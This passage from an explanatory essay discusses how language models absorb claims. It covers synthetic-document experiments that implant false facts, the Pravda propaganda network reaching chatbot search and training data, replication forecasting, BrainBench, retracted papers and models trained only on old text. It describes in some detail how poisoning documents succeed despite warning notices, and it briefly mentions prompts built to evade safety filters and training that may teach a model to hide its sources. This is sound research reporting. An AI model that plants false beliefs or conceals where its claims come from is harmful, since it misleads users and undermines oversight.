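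A stricter version of the test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, and searched for any single direction in the activations that separated false from true. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
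|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

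A probe's ability to detect an invented fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up on this difference.

### Plausible and absurd facts

Absurd facts were also the hardest to implant by the other measures. Some of these beliefs were inconsistent. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text, so it only partly met the operational definition of belief.

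Slocum and colleagues measured each fact's plausibility to the original model as the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the 24 facts took hold on most tests. The model's own ratings of plausibility on a scale from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

Bayes's rule gives a similar pattern. If the documents multiply the odds of a claim by 1,000, a claim that started at 20% rises to 99.6%, while one that started at one in a million only reaches 0.1%. Training isn't literally Bayesian updating, but more documents did increase belief, and the increase was largest for absurd facts. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For one absurd fact, belief was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after training on 2,000 documents 20 times each.

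These thousands of documents all elaborate on one invented description, so by Goldman's reasoning they are worth about as much as a single source. A careful reader would discount them for this reason, but the models didn't. In tests of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones showed at least as much belief in the invented facts as the smaller ones.

Prior knowledge is therefore only a partial check. It works where the model has already learned the right answer from other texts, but fails for recent events and obscure details, where the model has little to compare a claim with. It would also count against a true discovery that contradicted the textbooks. It is little help to the reader of the ten medical books, because the herb seems about as likely to shorten a fever as not.

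### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false statements. Both versions reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

The models understood the warnings. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, they answered no and cited the warning. Apparently they either don't apply this judgment during training, or it doesn't stop them from learning the content. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the false text with or without a warning above it, and nothing in the documents penalizes the model for repeating the false claim later without the warning.

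Telling the model to pretend the facts were true worked better. The researchers fine-tuned it on conversations whose system prompt called the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer believed any of the facts. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in the absurd facts but only weakened belief in the others.

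Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend makes the model learn the facts as part of a role it can play, without changing how it normally answers. This explanation fits the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, but it is a guess, since nobody looked inside the model to see where the facts were stored.

### False facts in the prompt

False claims can also appear in a model's prompt, where the model can identify their source. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether training can make a model treat such a claim as its own knowledge. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning.

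Models that haven't had special training rarely accept a false fact without saying where it came from. In one test, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters accepted the false fact in 30% of its answers, but left out where the fact came from in only 8%. Naming the source is useful because it lets the user know that the source might be wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about many facts, with each document preceded by a tag that contained the fact. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the belief rate rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. The model had learned a general rule that whatever is in the tag is true, much as Krasheninnikov's models learned to rely on a tag with a good record. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false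 facts from two public data sets.

These beliefs were weaker than those of models fine-tuned on a single fact. The trained model gave in more often when a user told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. It also had more trouble with events that happened after its training data ended, although these had been among the easiest facts for Slocum and colleagues to implant. It knew nothing else about those events, so it tended to say that the information came from the prompt.

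Further training with a penalty for mentioning the tag raised the belief rate, but the researchers warn that this may only have taught the model to stop mentioning its source. As a second measure, they translated the model's activations into vocabulary and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared more often when the tag contained a false fact than when there was no fact. In the trained models, they appeared about as rarely as they did for a true fact.

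### Did pro-Russian websites change what chatbots say?

Slocum and colleagues wrote their own false documents. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether a real propaganda operation, the Pravda network, had achieved something similar. The network's websites republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. They publish at least 3.6 million articles a year, according to an estimate in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Many of the sites have broken scrolling and no search function, which suggests that people are not their main audience.

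In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported an audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time. They identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

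Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 yes/no questions, repeating each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

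The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the audits covered different chatbots and mostly different questions. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, and used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also accuse it of counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation, although The Decoder's breakdown lists these separately. Their own study was small and took place on a single day.

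Their more interesting result is which questions led to Pravda links.

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media have debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims, modelled on Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Chatbots cited Pravda when asked questions such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, but none did when asked whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds mainly poor ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman had created such a void artificially in the task where only 4chan had an answer.

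Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to "grooming", the deliberate seeding of falsehoods for chatbots to pick up. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. The pattern of links shows where Pravda gets through, but it is weak evidence of what its owners intend. A Lawfare article describing NewsGuard's audit also discusses how disinformation can exploit data voids, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest.

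### Training data or live search?

The press often took NewsGuard's audit as evidence about training. Meduza, for example, titled its 2025 article *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez are vaguer in their own summary, where they write that the network infiltrates the data chatbots retrieve and floods search results and web crawlers, which collect pages for search engines and training data.

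Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix, *Additional methodological details* (2025), that all the chatbots they tested could search the web and determined when to do so. The Pravda links almost certainly came from live search, because a model that isn't searching often invents web addresses, and the researchers found no invented ones.

The origin of the false answers is less clear. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or guessed. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help separate these possibilities.

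Later evidence shows that the network's articles do reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, found content from the Pravda network and other state-linked sources. In some cases, a major open model could be prompted to reproduce such content almost word for word. This proves that the model memorized the text, but not that it relies on it. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, memorizing text and relying on it did not always go together.

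A search engine can stop showing a site that publishes false claims, but DFRLab writes that once such content is in a model's parameters, only full retraining can remove it. This is probably too pessimistic, because Slocum and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to override what models had learned about past events. The same method should work for replacing false claims with true ones. But someone would first have to know which claims are false, and the false claims a model is most likely to learn are obscure ones that no reliable source has denied.

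## Research findings judged before anyone repeats the study

A reader who believes a published claim rarely learns whether she was right to. Science is a partial exception, because other researchers sometimes repeat a study. In a *replication*, they test the same question with new evidence, for example by running the experiment again with new participants. If someone predicted the result beforehand, the replication shows whether they were right.

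### About half of the findings hold up

In 2015, researchers reported replications of 100 psychology studies. Only about 36% produced statistically significant results similar to the originals, according to *Replication Crisis in Psychology, Second-Order Cybernetics, and Transactional Causality*. (A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.) In cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments held up when repeated, The New York Times (2026) reports. Replications of 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, which used about five times as many participants as the originals, succeeded in 13 cases (62%), according to The Living Library.

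The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, in fields from economics to education. About 49% of the papers replicated, counting each paper once, and 55% of the individual claims did. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

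A failed replication doesn't prove that a claim is false. Most of the SCORE replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the published size, but the true effect may be smaller. With about 330 participants, a study has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions the SCORE team tried. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, concludes that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the matter. Because replication results are sometimes wrong, even a perfect judge of the truth would lose some points when scored against them.

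Many findings fail to replicate partly because journals prefer positive results. In a sample of 200 papers, the SCORE team estimated that 90% of reported results were significant. If 20 teams look for an effect that doesn't exist, on average one will seem to find it by chance. If only that team publishes, a reader who counts papers will see one in favour and none against.

### Learning from earlier replications

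Some forecasting programs are trained on papers that other researchers have already tried to replicate, then used to predict whether new findings will replicate, much as Goldman's layperson uses a track record. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four replication projects. The models were right about 70% of the time, and 71% in a further preregistered test.

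Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, used the words of the papers. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020) describes the method:

1. A program went through two million scientific abstracts and counted how often each word appeared next to every other word. This produced a numerical map of how scientists use words.
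2. The researchers gave it the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate. From these it learned which patterns of wording went with failure.
3. They tested it on hundreds of other papers that researchers had tried to replicate. It was right 65% to 78% of the time.

Kellogg Insight compares the program with prediction markets, in which scientists bet on which studies will replicate. The markets were right 71% to 85% of the time, but a market can take months, while the program needs minutes per paper. Both figures look less impressive given that predicting failure every time would have been right for 60% of the training papers.

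The text also predicted replication better than reported numbers such as sample sizes and significance levels did. "The numerical values were basically uncorrelated with replication," Uzzi says in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”*. This is hard to reconcile with Altmejd and colleagues' results, since their models used such statistics along with facts about the papers and their authors. The numbers may be more useful in some collections of studies than in others.

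Uzzi suggests that wording helps predict whether a finding will replicate because researchers reveal their doubts in their writing without noticing. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) raises another possibility, that authors with weaker results try harder to persuade. In both cases the signal is a matter of style, so authors could learn to avoid it if journals began to screen papers for wording.

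### Fourteen thousand psychology papers

The same three researchers then trained a model on 388 papers with known replication outcomes and applied it to more than 14,000 psychology papers published over 20 years. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) reports that experiments had lower predicted replication rates than other kinds of study. Papers by authors with more publications and greater citation impact had higher predicted rates, but the prestige of the authors' university and the paper's own citation count made no difference. Papers that attracted media attention were more likely to fail to replicate.

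These patterns describe the model's predictions, because nobody had tried to replicate most of the 14,000 papers. If the patterns are real, an author's record is a better guide to whether a paper will replicate than the name of her university.

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt Wu and colleagues' model and found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 papers. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can classify the second correctly by memorizing the first. Three papers also had contradictory labels. The rebuilt model was right 63% of the time, compared with the 68% originally reported. After they removed the problem papers and adjusted the settings, it reached 70%, so the duplicates don't seem to explain the original result.

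Their other, more serious criticism is that the model's predictions correlate with measures of language, such as the number of nouns. They tested 220 of these measures and found significant correlations for 75, when chance would produce about 11. Only five remained significant after a stricter correction for the number of tests, but one of these was fairly strong. Papers with more named entities (people, places, organizations and so on) received lower scores.

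A model that predicts replication might only be detecting which field a paper comes from. Suppose half the papers come from a field where 70% of findings replicate and half from one where 30% do. A model that predicts success for every paper in the first field and failure for every paper in the second will be right 70% of the time, even though it can't distinguish findings that replicate from those that don't within either field. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos warn that journals have their own writing styles, which could produce this effect. Yang and colleagues found no evidence in 2020 that discipline affected their predictions, so the question remains open.

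### People did better than the machines in SCORE

SCORE compared human and machine forecasts on a wider range of subjects. People forecast replications through structured group discussions and prediction markets. By the best measure for each method, they were right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Since about half of the papers replicated, this is much better than guessing.

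*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems designed to predict experts' assessments. One was a prediction market in which programs traded instead of people. None of the systems was consistently effective. They matched the overall distribution of the experts' assessments moderately well but couldn't separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

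Even the average level of optimism may not carry over to new papers. The Center for Open Science has since run a forecasting competition in which teams could see the outcomes of earlier rounds. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, and the third used 41 claims from a project on health behaviour. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the earlier outcomes led teams to expect a replication rate about ten percentage points too high. With so few claims, this is only a hint, but it shows the risk of learning from other people's replications, since the new findings may come from a field that is more or less reliable than the old ones.

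### BrainBench: models that have only read the literature

A language model can also make forecasts without training on replication outcomes. It is then closer to the position of the woman with the ten medical books. The best-known test of this kind is BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues presented in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024).

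The researchers took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For instance, a drug that increased activity in one brain region might now decrease it. Neuroscientists saw both versions and had to pick the real one. The researchers also calculated the probability each language model assigned to the words of each version, and counted the more probable version as the model's choice.

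On average, the models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Even the neuroscientists who knew most about the topic were right only 66% of the time. Further training on neuroscience papers improved one model by about three percentage points.

The models may have seen the papers during training and recognized the real abstracts instead of predicting the results. A model that otherwise did as well as the neuroscientists would have had to memorize about half of the abstracts to reach 81%. The researchers checked for memorization by comparing how predictable each text was for a model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorized text, such as the Gettysburg Address, is far more predictable for the model than you would expect from its compressibility. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern. In a later experiment, the team trained a small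 model from scratch on neuroscience papers from before 2023, and it roughly matched the human experts. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result, though a model could still have read about a finding in a preprint or a conference summary.

A bigger problem for judging which experts are right is that BrainBench counts the published result as correct, whether or not it would replicate. If a whole field shares a mistaken theory and keeps publishing results that fit it, a model that has learned the theory will score well. The test shows that models can predict what neuroscientists will report, which is useful for planning experiments, but it doesn't show that they can tell which reports are true.

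Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had language models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies, nine of which had replicated. They checked whether the simulated answers supported each original finding and scored the models against the replication results. Mistral 7B did best, with an F1 score of 77%. GPT-4o and Llama 3 scored 67%, and Qwen 2 scored 55%.

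These scores are weak evidence of any skill. If the F1 score treats "replicates" as the answer to be found, saying "replicates" for all 14 studies would give 78%, slightly more than the best model. The models may also have read about the replications. And simulated people can be too similar. Researchers often measure an effect as

*d* = difference between the group averages / standard deviation within the groups.

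A half-point difference gives *d* = 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but *d* = 2 if it is 0.25. Saynova and colleagues found that low sampling temperatures, which make a model's answers more alike, biased the estimated effects.

In other work, models forecast the results of experiments directly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). A model with this ability could flag surprising published results, but a reader couldn't tell from the forecast alone whether a surprising result was a mistake or a discovery.

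### Retracted papers stay in the training text

Journals sometimes retract a paper because of fraud or serious error. A careful reader who learns of the retraction will stop relying on the paper. A language model may have trained on the paper, articles that cite it, and the retraction notice as separate documents.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 papers, most of them retracted. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and most of the papers received high marks. For each of 61 claims from retracted papers, the researchers also asked the model ten times whether it was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive.

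The first test doesn't show what the model believes, because the model had to assess quality and a retracted paper can be well written. The second test is closer to the operational definition of belief, although some claims in a retracted paper may be true. The model was a small one from 2024 without web search, so current systems may do better.

There is reason to expect the problem, however, because frequency matching favours a finding if more documents repeat it than report its retraction. Criticism doesn't necessarily stop a finding from spreading, either. Yang and colleagues note that papers that fail to replicate circulate through the literature as quickly as those that succeed. Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a warning at the top of the retracted paper might not be enough, at least if its claims were plausible.

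### Models that stopped reading in 1913 or 1930

We can also test judgments against the history of science, because we know the outcome of many old disputes. Before 1914, for example, writers often attributed the disease beriberi to a fungus, but it is caused by a nutritional deficiency. Could a model trained only on what people wrote at the time have told which side was right?

A modern model can't take this test because it has already learned the outcome from its training data. Telling it to ignore later knowledge doesn't help much. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked models to answer questions as a writer of the period would. Expert readers found GPT-4o's answers plausible for 1914 only 64% of the time. Some models revealed later knowledge by remarking that something was not yet known in 1914. The period texts included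 an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, but the researchers tested whether the answers sounded authentic, not whether a model could find the right cause.

The alternative is to train a model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its training text dates from 1700 to 1913, and nearly 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's library. To keep modern ideas out of the fine-tuning, they built the example answers almost entirely from words in the old passages. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, describe a larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents from before 1930.

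Luo and colleagues tested whether language models with a training cutoff contain information from after that date. The models predicted text about events after the cutoff less well than text about earlier events, while a modern Llama model showed no such change. The researchers also asked the models about individual events and required answers to include the correct year and some further information.

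| Model | Events before the cutoff that it knew | Events after the cutoff that it knew |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |

Some later information still gets into the models. TypewriterLM's answers mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals or book series that had begun before 1913. The library had dated some later volumes by the year their series started. Talkie could also name the US president of 1936.

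Nobody appears to have tested whether either model, given scientific claims that were later overturned, can pick the side that turned out to be right. Luo and colleagues measured knowledge of events, general language skills and school-level science. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either talkie or a modern model, to see whether talkie would change their view that people used to be more moral.

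Such a test would need disputes chosen without regard to how they ended, so that it included those the majority got right. Suppose most writers in 1913 were right on 80 of 100 disputed questions. A model that always sides with the majority would then score 80%. If researchers tested it only on famous errors of the period, it would score zero, and a model that always contradicted the majority would score 100%.

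TypewriterLM recalls so few events that the test may also be uninformative, since a wrong answer about beriberi might only mean the model had learned almost nothing about the disease. Talkie is a better candidate, but even one misdated medical journal in its training data might contain the answer, which could spoil the result.
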